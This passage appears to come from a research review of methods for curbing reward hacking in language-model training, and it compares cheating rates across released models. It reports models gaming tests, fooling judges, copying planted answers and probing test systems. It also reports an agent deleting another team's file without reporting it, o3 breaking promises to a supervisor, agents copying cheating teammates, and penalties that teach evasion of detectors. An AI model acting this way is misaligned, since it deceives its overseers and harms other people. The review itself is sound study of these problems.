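Neither explanation is easy to reconcile with the rewards. With a perfect detector, a cheating answer earns 0.5, the same as that failed program would earn in the control's environment. A correct program normally earns 3.5 in both. The penalty therefore has almost the same effect on rewards as closing the loophole, so we should expect similar accuracy.

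One remaining difference is that the control's prompt did not mention a test function, and mentioning one may have changed how the model approached the problems. Training another control with the penalised models' prompt, but with a test function that the model cannot replace, would check this. If that control matched the penalised models, the prompt's wording would explain the gap.

Other experiments could test the researchers' explanations. If the control wastes effort on test functions, its answers should contain them, and penalising those answers should raise its accuracy. If the benefit comes from discouraging poor reasoning, penalising badly reasoned answers in the control's environment should help even when those answers contain no test function.

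Chance is also a plausible explanation. The significance test averaged the three runs of each method and compared the averages problem by problem, so it did not account for variation between training runs. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the averages of two sets of three equivalent runs will differ by at least 2 points about 22% of the time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper on the same coding task, claims only that the best methods perform comparably to the control, and this more modest claim seems better supported.

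### How false alarms make the penalty partly blanket

If a detector judged 90% of cheating answers and 90% of honest answers correctly, more than 99% of the penalties at the start of training would fall on honest answers. Each training step used 256 answers, and at the starting cheating rate of 0.09%, about 0.2 of them would involve cheating. The detector would wrongly flag about 26 honest answers per step.

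Random false alarms add noise to the rewards, but honest programs that are correct still score 3 points more on average than honest ones that fail. The noise matters because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems, its initial rate on the training set. Without false alarms, the rewards have a standard deviation of 3 × √(0.2 × 0.8), or 1.2, so a correct answer leads a failed one by 3/1.2 = 2.5 standard deviations. Penalising a random 10% of answers by 3 points raises the standard deviation to 1.5 and cuts the lead to 2, which weakens the training signal towards correct programs by 20%.

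A weak detector may also fail to make honesty pay. If the detector's accuracy is a and the model solves a share s of problems, the average rewards are:

cheating: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

Honest attempts earn more when s is greater than 2(1 − a).

| Detector accuracy | Honest answers penalised, out of 256 | Loss of push towards correct programs | Solve rate needed for honesty to pay |
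|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% | Above 0% |
| 90% | 26 | 20% | Above 20% |
| 70% | 77 | 34% | Above 60% |
| 50% | 128 | 38% | Honesty never pays |

Wong and colleagues give the example of a 90%-accurate detector and a model that solves about 35% of problems. Cheating then receives an average reward of 0.8, while honest attempts average about 1.25. But GRPO compares answers to the same problem, and an honest attempt at a problem the model cannot solve receives only 0.2. Cheating can therefore still become more common on the hardest problems.

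Raising the penalty to 4 points would fix this, since cheating would then earn −0.1 and an honest failure 0.1. But the same false alarms would weaken the push towards correct programs by 29% instead of 20%.

In practice, false alarms may not be random. If a detector flags 30% of correct programs and 10% of failed ones, perhaps because correct programs are longer, the average lead of a correct program over a failed one shrinks from 3 points to 2.4. More data would not remove this bias, because the penalty would train the model to avoid features of good answers.

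### A larger test with less specialised detectors

The second round used ten runs per method and 400 training steps. Wong and colleagues replaced the specialised probe with one trained on general examples of deception, and used a larger judge, Qwen3-235B, whose prompt described reward hacking without revealing the loophole. With either detector, the model still learned to cheat in most penalised runs. Final accuracy was slightly lower than the starting model's with the probe and slightly higher with the judge, but far below the control's in both cases.

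The judges' accuracy before training did not predict how well the penalty worked. Qwen3-235B and a more capable judge, GLM 5.1, both classified about 85% of a fixed set of answers correctly, but models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3-235B. Detectors can lose accuracy during training as the model's answers change.

Light penalties did not reduce cheating, but a stronger penalty sometimes damaged capability. When the penalty's weight was doubled and it grew with the detector's score, the number of problems the model solved fell by more than half from its starting level in 40% of runs.

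The researchers then improved their detectors by making them more sensitive, using easier training problems, and either choosing a stronger judge or discarding the answers a probe flagged. They tested these changes on two other tasks. In a medical chat task, the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved judge reduced this behaviour to the control's level, and accuracy was no lower than with unpenalised training.

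The second task was writing short biographies, where a reward for detail led the model to invent facts. The improved judge cut the cheating rate by 86 percentage points, but the model still learned less than it did from honest training. Wikipedia supported 23% of the model's facts before training, 49% in the control and 32% with the judge, so the penalised model made only about a third of the control's gain. The study's overall performance score did not reflect this loss because it also rewarded detail. The unpenalised model scored higher than the penalised one, even though only 11% of its facts were supported.

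Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without affecting performance. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports a large improvement in a similar LeetCode environment from changing how strongly GRPO reinforces each answer. For Qwen3-4B, the best version of this method reduced cheating from 79.0% to 18.1% and raised the share of problems solved from 11.5% to 20.1%. The baseline was a model that had learned to cheat, so these gains do not show how much learning the method preserved compared with a control.

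### Penalising an inferred part of the reward

Instead of flagging whole answers, a developer could penalise the part of the reward that encourages exploits. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, do this for chatbots that have already been trained on human preferences. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a new scoring network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers from the starting model. Training makes high-reward answers more common, so the network's scores approximate the reward behind the change.
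2. Split each score into a sum of contributions from many internal features.
3. Compare these contributions with those on a small set of known exploits, typically 100 to 500 examples. A feature counts as suspicious if it raises the reward on exploits and its contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal.
4. Train the model again on the clean part of the score minus a multiple of the suspicious part, with a KL penalty for moving away from the existing model.

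The table compares this with other training methods. The gold reward comes from one set of experiments and the refusal rates from another.

| Method | Gold reward | Proxy reward minus gold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Reward only the clean part | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
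| Also penalise the suspicious part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

The targeted penalty improved the gold reward more than the KL penalty did, and it reduced needless refusals without making the model more willing to answer harmful requests. This is good evidence on the trained tasks, but the effect on other abilities is less clear. Beigi and colleagues say that the repaired models' capabilities stay within 3% of the original model's, but the knowledge and mathematics scores they report are for models trained on the whole reconstructed reward, before any repair. The original model is also a weak baseline because it had already learned the exploits.

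The method can still raise false alarms because a feature can have both good and bad uses. For a reward that favoured long answers, it flagged 22 features, five of which involved unnecessary caveats. If those features are also active when a caveat is needed, the penalty will discourage useful caveats.

### Intervening after training

*Activation capping* changes the model's internal activations while it writes and leaves training unchanged. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3.5-27B in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They found a direction u in activation space that points towards cheating by comparing activations from passages where the model planned to cheat with those from passages where it declined to.

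Let h be the activations at one layer for the current token, p how far they extend along u, and τ the cap. The method replaces h with

h − max(0, p − τ)·u.

The intervention leaves activations below the cap unchanged and lowers those above it to the cap. Like a penalty on detected cheating, it is therefore targeted, but it can raise false alarms if honest reasoning also crosses the cap.

Meek and colleagues tested the method on 30 programming tasks with corrupted tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. They measured capability on the original versions of these tasks. Each rate in the table comes from 60 attempts. A lower cap is stricter.

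| Cap | Cheated on corrupted tasks | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| 0 | 10% | 75% |
| −4 | 5% | 77% |
| −8 | 3% | 77% |
| −12 | 0% | 72% |
| −16 | 0% | 73% |

A cap of −8 removed most of the cheating with no visible loss of capability, but the test was too small to rule out a loss. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in solve rate runs from about −14 to +17 points. Caps along a different direction, found by optimisation, also reduced cheating to 3% or less, but the solve rate fell to between 63% and 70%.

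The loss of capability was easier to see on written tasks outside programming. Adding an optimised direction to every token, without a cap, reduced cheating from 42% to 12% at one strength and raised the share of broken answers from 4% to 6%. At a higher strength, cheating fell to 6% and broken answers rose to 11%.

Capping also cannot give a model skills it failed to learn. Qwen3.5-27B could already solve most of the original tasks, so it still had useful ability after cheating was suppressed. A model that spent its training overwriting tests instead of solving problems would still need to learn to program.

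## Penalising steep gradients instead of distance

A developer without a cheating detector can penalise steepness instead of distance or high scores. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Johannes Ackermann and three co-authors, proposes such a penalty, based on how sharply the average proxy score changes when the model's parameters change slightly. The reasoning is that exploits often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change makes the score drop sharply. For example, a wrong answer may get full marks from a language-model judge because of a strange arrangement of brackets, but nothing once the brackets are removed. A good answer should keep most of its score when its wording changes a little. A model that avoids narrow peaks might therefore avoid many exploits without having to stay near its starting point.

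Of the results so far, these seem to come closest to showing a penalty that doesn't reduce capability. In most of the experiments, the model with a gradient penalty did better at the trained task than models with a KL penalty or no penalty.

### How the penalty works

Let J(φ) be the average proxy score of a model with parameters φ. The gradient ∇J lists how fast J changes with each parameter, and its length ‖∇J‖ measures steepness. Training tries to maximise

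J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The gradient is zero at the exact top of every peak, however narrow, so the penalty acts only while the model is climbing or when noise in training moves it around the top. Suppose the score falls by ½hx² at a distance x from the top. The slope there is hx, so if the model is typically a distance s from the top, the penalty is about γh²s². For the same s, a peak ten times as sharp has a penalty a hundred times as large.

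An exact update would require second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a large model. Ackermann and colleagues use an approximation instead:

1. Generate and score a batch of answers, and compute the gradient g₁ of the training loss (minus the average reward).
2. Move the parameters by ε·g₁, to a slightly worse point.
3. Compute the gradient g₂ there, using the same answers and scores.
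4. Restore the parameters and update them with g₁ + (γ/ε)(g₂ − g₁).

In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so g₁ cancels and the update is g₂. Suppose a model is at the foot of a narrow peak, where the slope gets steeper with every step up, and the gradient towards the peak is 1 at the current point and 0.95 at the slightly worse one. With γ = ε, the update is 0.95. With γ = 30ε, a ratio used in some of the chatbot runs, it is 1 − 30 × 0.05 = −0.5, which moves the model away from the peak.

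The penalty adds little to the total training time because generating answers takes most of it. On one set of mathematics problems, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, and the penalty lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

### From small gradients to accurate rewards

The theoretical argument has three steps:

1. Penalising the gradient steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely lower the average score.
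2. At a flat maximum, the model rarely produces two similar answers with very different proxy scores.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, each such pair reveals an error in the proxy. Fewer of these pairs means less error of this kind.

The second step treats answers as points in a continuous space. It assumes that the model draws each answer from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, that the parameters control only the centre, and that the proxy's slope never changes abruptly. A flat maximum then limits the slope at the centre, so no two answers within some region around the centre form a sharp pair. A sharp pair must include at least one answer outside that region, so the probability of drawing one is at most twice the probability that a single answer falls outside.

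The third step puts a number on the error. Let f be the probability that two answers from the model are within some small distance of each other but differ by more than k in proxy score. Let ℓ, which must be less than k, be the most that the true reward can change over that distance. The proxy's loss on comparisons, which is the quantity that reward-model training minimises, is then higher than the true reward's by at least

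2[σ(k) − σ(ℓ)]² × f,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. With k = 2, ℓ = 0.1 and f = 10%, the excess is at least 0.025. For comparison, guessing at random has a loss of 0.69.

This formula gives only a minimum error. Removing every sharp pair lowers that minimum to zero, but the proxy can still be inaccurate. For example, a reward model that overrates a whole family of bad answers by the same amount has no sharp pairs within that family. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether their penalty keeps a model away from maxima that are flat but wrong.

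They also acknowledge that language models output discrete tokens, so there is no obvious way to measure the distance between answers. They suggest measuring it in the model's internal representation. Even then, the assumption that the true reward changes gradually is doubtful for mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

The three-answer example shows how the penalty could work against capability. Suppose the model has one adjustable parameter per answer, which sets how likely that answer is. When two answers are equally likely and differ in proxy score by d, the squared gradient is d²/8. Halfway through the useful change from the mediocre answer B to the good answer A, d is 0.14. Halfway through the harmful change from A to the bad answer C, d is only 0.02. The penalty on the useful change is therefore 49 times as large. A steepness penalty helps only if exploits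 are steeper than useful changes, which is an empirical question.

### Resets as a hidden gradient penalty

The first evidence comes from periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference model, which in theory is equivalent to weakening the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues argue that in practice resets also lead to a flatter maximum, because the proxy score soon levels off after each reset and noisy updates then tend to move the model towards flatter regions.

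In one run, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The gradient grew just after each reset and shrank once the proxy score had levelled off. The reward model's loss on the current model's answers fell with it, as did sharpness, measured as the largest drop in score from 32 random changes to the parameters. This fits the theory, but three quantities falling together in one run does not show that flatness made the reward model more accurate.

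The table gives the share of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to the reference summary.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

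Resets gave large improvements for three of the four models and none for the fourth. A weaker KL penalty could not reproduce these improvements. In theory, a penalty of 0.3 after five resets should match a fixed penalty of 0.06. The two runs had similar proxy scores, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score. This is a stronger result than Gao, Schulman and Hilton's, because their KL penalty only stopped the model earlier on the same curve.

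Flatness may not explain all of the improvement. Gradually weakening the KL penalty without resetting the reference recovered part of it. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the rest to resets keeping the model close to the good region it found in the previous stage, which could help even if that region isn't flat.

The explicit gradient penalty appears to do worse than resets on this task. In a side experiment with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, four penalty strengths, from weakest to strongest, gave win rates of 48.7%, 58.4%, 55.5% and 47.6%. The best of these is below the 62.2% for a fixed KL penalty and the 78.1% for resets, although the runs may have differed in length. The strongest penalty scored 10.8 points below the best one, so too much of this penalty reduces capability.

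### Chatbot win rates

The main chatbot experiment used AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences for training the reward models and compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. The gradient-penalty runs had no KL penalty.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
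| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The comparison is fairer than many in this field. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, at a point chosen by its win rate during training, so the unpenalised models had not trained past their best point. They also didn't tune the gradient penalty more than the other methods. At 3 billion parameters, they tried one gradient penalty strength, two KL weights and three weights for resets. Each method used the learning rate that worked best for it on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

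A bigger weakness is that the 3-billion-parameter column reports only one run of each method. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on AlpacaFarm with three seeds, and ordinary training had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. With that much variation, single runs of two equally good methods would differ by at least 6.4 points, the gradient penalty's lead over KL, about a quarter of the time. They would differ by at least 15 points, its lead over no penalty, less than 1% of the time.

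At 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers repeated the whole process three times, including training a new reward model.

| Training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% | 30.4% |
| KL penalty with resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% | 30.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |

The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in all three runs, by 2.2 points on average, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is −0.1 to +4.4 points. It also reached its stopping point sooner each time, perhaps partly because it used a higher learning rate.

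In Run 3, which had the most accurate reward model, resets beat the gradient penalty by 2.2 points. The penalty is most likely to reduce performance in this situation, because a more accurate reward model leaves fewer exploits to avoid while the penalty still discourages steep improvements. One run is not enough to confirm this.

Because GPT-4.1-nano also judged the results, any trick that fools it counts as an improvement. The mathematics experiments avoid this problem by measuring accuracy against known answers.

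### Mathematics with a rule-based reward

On GSM8K, a rule-based reward gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for following the required format. The second pair of columns shows accuracy when a language-model judge replaced the check for correctness.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
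| No penalty | 46.7% | 72.9% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.3% | 72.4% | 26.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 50.9% | 75.7% | 42.8% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty slightly lowered accuracy. Li and colleagues describe this as compatible with their own findings on checkers that make mistakes. The gradient penalty raised accuracy by 4.2 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the larger model's gain is about −0.5 to +6.1 points. That interval doesn't account for variation between training runs.

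Ackermann and colleagues explain the gain by noting that the unpenalised model concentrated on format, which is easier to learn than arithmetic. The penalised model was slightly worse at following the format but better at solving the problems, which would be a drawback for a user who needs the exact format. The researchers call the focus on format a kind of reward hacking, but a correct, well-formatted answer earns the most reward, so the reward did not favour giving up accuracy for format. The penalty seems to have changed what the model learned in the available time.

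They give a similar explanation for MATH, a harder set of problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 46.3% and reached 54.8% without a penalty and 57.6% with the gradient penalty. The next table groups the questions by how often the starting model answered questions of the same type correctly.

| Starting accuracy | No penalty: step 250 | No penalty: step 1,000 | Gradient penalty: step 250 | Gradient penalty: step 1,000 |
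|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 15.2% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| 20–40% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| 40–60% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| 60–80% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| Above 80% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

The researchers conclude that the unpenalised model kept improving on easy questions at the expense of hard ones. The figures only partly support this. After step 250 the model improved on the easiest group of questions and declined on the other four, but its largest decline, 2.3 points, was on the second-easiest group, and it lost only 0.9 points on the hardest. This looks more like a general decline late in training than a shift towards easy questions.

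The unpenalised model's decline also inflates the gradient penalty's apparent benefit. Averaged equally over the five groups, the penalty's lead is 2.5 points at step 1,000, but 1.3 points when measured against the unpenalised model's best checkpoint, at step 500. Nothing in the table suggests a loss of capability on these questions.

None of these experiments tested abilities outside the trained task, and a KL penalty can help protect those abilities. A gradient penalty does not limit how far the model moves from its starting point, so the model could gain accuracy on MATH while losing some other skill, and these experiments would not detect the loss.

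### Mathematics with a judge that the model can fool

The largest gains came when a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, given the right answer, scored each solution's correctness from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the model being trained learned to confuse this judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and accuracy fell to about 2%. The gradient grew when the hacking began, as the theory predicts for an exploit on a narrow peak.

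The unpenalised model had only 2% accuracy, so the runs on the rule-based reward, where there was no judge to exploit, are a better comparison. For the larger model, unpenalised training on that reward raised accuracy by 35.4 points. Training against the judge with the gradient penalty raised it by 30.3 points, or 86% of that gain, while training with the KL penalty achieved 51% of it. For the smaller model, the figures were 91% and 54%.

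The gradient penalty therefore preserved most, but not all, of the available learning. The larger model's 5-point shortfall may come from the penalty, ordinary errors by the judge, or remaining hacking. The KL comparison is weak because the researchers used a single KL weight, 0.05, and did not tune it for this task. A different weight might have closed part of the gap.

Improving the judge had the same benefit. Training the smaller model with the gradient penalty and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge took 84 minutes. Training without the penalty but with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached similar accuracy in 88 minutes.

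### An exploit that the penalty only delayed

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the gradient penalty on a different exploit. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of loophole and explained that the answer is disguised as a problem ID. A model can copy the answer and write plausible reasoning around it.

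The table shows the true reward, measured on problems without the planted answer. All the runs also had a very small KL penalty.

| Training | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Updates restricted to trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

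Sharpness-aware minimisation, which is closely related to the gradient penalty, updates the model using the gradient at the worst nearby point. Both methods delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The copying exploit may be a flat maximum rather than a narrow peak, because copying works on every problem and a small change to the parameters need not disrupt it.

Deng and colleagues explain this differently, saying that the gradient penalty limits the size of updates but doesn't control their direction. Their own method allows only updates along directions that the model learned from a few steps of supervised training on clean data, so it uses information about good behaviour that a gradient penalty lacks. They call the study preliminary and don't describe how they tuned the gradient penalty, so a stronger setting might have worked for longer. All four methods peaked at similar levels,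 so a developer who could identify the best checkpoint would have lost little by using no penalty.

Ackermann and colleagues changed "prevents" in the title of their preprint, which Deng and colleagues cite, to "mitigates" in the conference version, and the milder word fits their result better. They warn that their theory covers only some kinds of reward hacking and that developers should monitor for others, but they still consider the gradient penalty a promising candidate to replace KL penalties completely. Ono and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that paper, are more cautious in later work about doing without KL. Their method gives less weight to answers for which a small change in the reward model would reverse the direction of the update. When the KL weight was only 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without this method.

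### The cost when there is nothing to hack

If a flatness penalty helps by steering models away from exploits, it should help less when the reward is accurate. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) provide a test in *Flat-RLVR*, although they were trying to keep models' answers varied, not to prevent hacking. They applied sharpness-aware minimisation at regular intervals while training small models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers could be checked reliably. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of 256 did, averaged over three seeds.

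| Model and task | Ordinary: one attempt | Flat: one attempt | Ordinary: 256 attempts | Flat: 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 15.6% | 15.2% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| 3B, mathematics | 18.5% | 18.2% | 59.4% | 61.4% |
| 1.5B, programming | 56.7% | 54.5% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

The losses on single attempts in mathematics are too small to distinguish from chance. The loss in programming is clearer because results varied very little between seeds. Ordinary training raised the model's single-attempt score by 14.4 points, from 42.3% to 56.7%, and the flatness method raised it by 2.2 points less. But the flatness method preserved more of the model's ability to find a solution in many attempts, a score that was 91.5% before training.

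Applying the method every five steps instead of every ten further improved the results with many attempts, but also further lowered single-attempt accuracy by a noticeable amount. Kim and colleagues also changed the training in other ways, such as adjusting the method's strength to each problem's difficulty, so flatness may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Whether the method reduces capability here depends on how people use the model. It helps a developer who can check 256 candidate programs but gives a slightly worse model to a user who asks for only one.

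## Cheating and capability across released models

The leading models of late 2026 show that an AI system can be highly capable and still rarely cheat when tested. They don't show whether a penalty caused the low rate of cheating or how much it reduced capability, because developers don't release a version of the same model trained without the penalty.

The broadest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks gives 20 models ordinary tasks to carry out as agents that take actions on a computer. It measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test material private to keep it out of training data.

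*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts as cheating tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
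|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The ranking near the top is uncertain. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so 0.8% could mean that Astra cheated in one of the five runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is too large to be due to chance.

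An agent that refused every task would never cheat, so these rates should be read alongside a measure of capability. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Gemini 4 Neon third on its overall index in November 2026, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. All three models cheated in at most 8% of runs, so high capability doesn't require frequent cheating, at least on tasks like Gray Swan's.

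### Why released models can't reveal a penalty's cost

Suppose a penalty lowers a large model's capability score from 80 to 75, and a smaller rival trained without any penalty scores 70. The penalised model cheats less and scores higher than the rival, so comparing the two doesn't show the 5-point loss. Measuring that loss requires an unpenalised version of the large model, which outsiders can't test and which may not exist.

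It is also unclear whether the low cheating rates come from penalties. Developers disclose little about how they train their best models, and many published recipes for checkable tasks have dropped the KL penalty. A company could reduce cheating without a penalty by closing loopholes in its training tasks. A more capable model may also cheat less because it can do more of the tasks honestly. Low cheating and high capability would then go together even if every penalty substantially reduced capability.

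Comparing models from the same developer removes some of these differences. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate was 10 points lower than Claude Opus 5's, and Faisal reports rates of 8.0% to 19.5% for the Gemini 4 models, far below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But a new version can differ from the last in size, training data and length of training, as well as in any measures against cheating.

A low cheating rate on one benchmark may not carry over to other work either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time on the institute's cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This figure doesn't contradict Gray Swan's, because it comes from an older model on a different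 kind of task.

Other agents can also affect how often a model cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A penalty that looks effective on single agents could therefore fail when the same model works in a team.

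### Capability scores that include cheating

Cheating also distorts the capability scores in this comparison. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from files belonging to the test system. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

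A penalty that stopped all of this cheating and changed nothing else would lower the average pass rate by 15 points without removing any real ability. The true solve rate might rise, because a model that looked up an answer could sometimes have worked it out itself.

The same problem affects ordinary programming benchmarks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how the software company Cursor audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Cursor used a language model to review the attempts, and it attributed 63% of the successes to retrieving a known solution. Rankings based on such scores can favour the models that cheat most, so a fair comparison has to exclude successes obtained by cheating.

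Kouremetis found that the strictest anti-cheating prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% of runs to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under the anti-cheating prompts. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test system, so counting only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

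A model may behave well because it has learned what its grader rewards, and behave differently when it expects a different reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this tendency *reward-seeking*. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they test for it by measuring how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

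They train two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents state that the grader rewards some feature and that the developer prefers its opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader rewards it − rate when the developer prefers it.

A model might write more of a certain kind of code after reading that graders reward it only because the documents made that code more familiar, or because it inferred that users want it too. Training a second copy on documents that reverse the graders' preferences helps separate these effects from loyalty to the grader. Putting the claims in training documents instead of the prompt also makes the model less likely to disbelieve them or treat them as a test.

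The researchers applied this to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved partway through training that focused on capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say grader rewards completing the task | Documents say grader rewards honesty | Gap |
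|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Visible misbehaviour can fall during training while the model's good behaviour comes to depend more on what it expects the grader to reward. Broken promises fell from 24% to 9%, so a tester who saw only the honesty column might conclude that the model had become more honest, but the other column is evidence of the opposite.

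Each rate comes from about 300 runs, so the difference between the two gaps is very unlikely to be due to chance. Harmless choices of coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use, provided a second source of evidence. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, changed comparatively little. Earlier work by OpenAI also found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about their situation, including grading and oversight, as capability training went on.

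The method also identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. The average gap for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, rose from 33 points to 86 after that training. The gap for Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which was consistent with its trainers' view that it had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

The o3 result calls for caution. On the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent whichever side the grader took. The trend in coding style also varied between evaluations. o3 is also an old model, so these figures don't measure how much reward-seeking remains in Astra or Fable 5.2 after safety training.

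The result still matters for judging penalties. In a summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same researchers suggest that training against misbehaviour may change a model's beliefs about what earns reward but not its underlying preferences. A penalty with this effect could look successful, with little cheating in tests and no loss of capability, because it had changed so little. More generally, penalising only the violations a detector catches can encourage the ones it misses.

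This may be hard to expose with benchmarks. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a user and a grader as a test, and then wrote the code the user wanted. They chose such examples for illustration, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

### The case for less reinforcement learning

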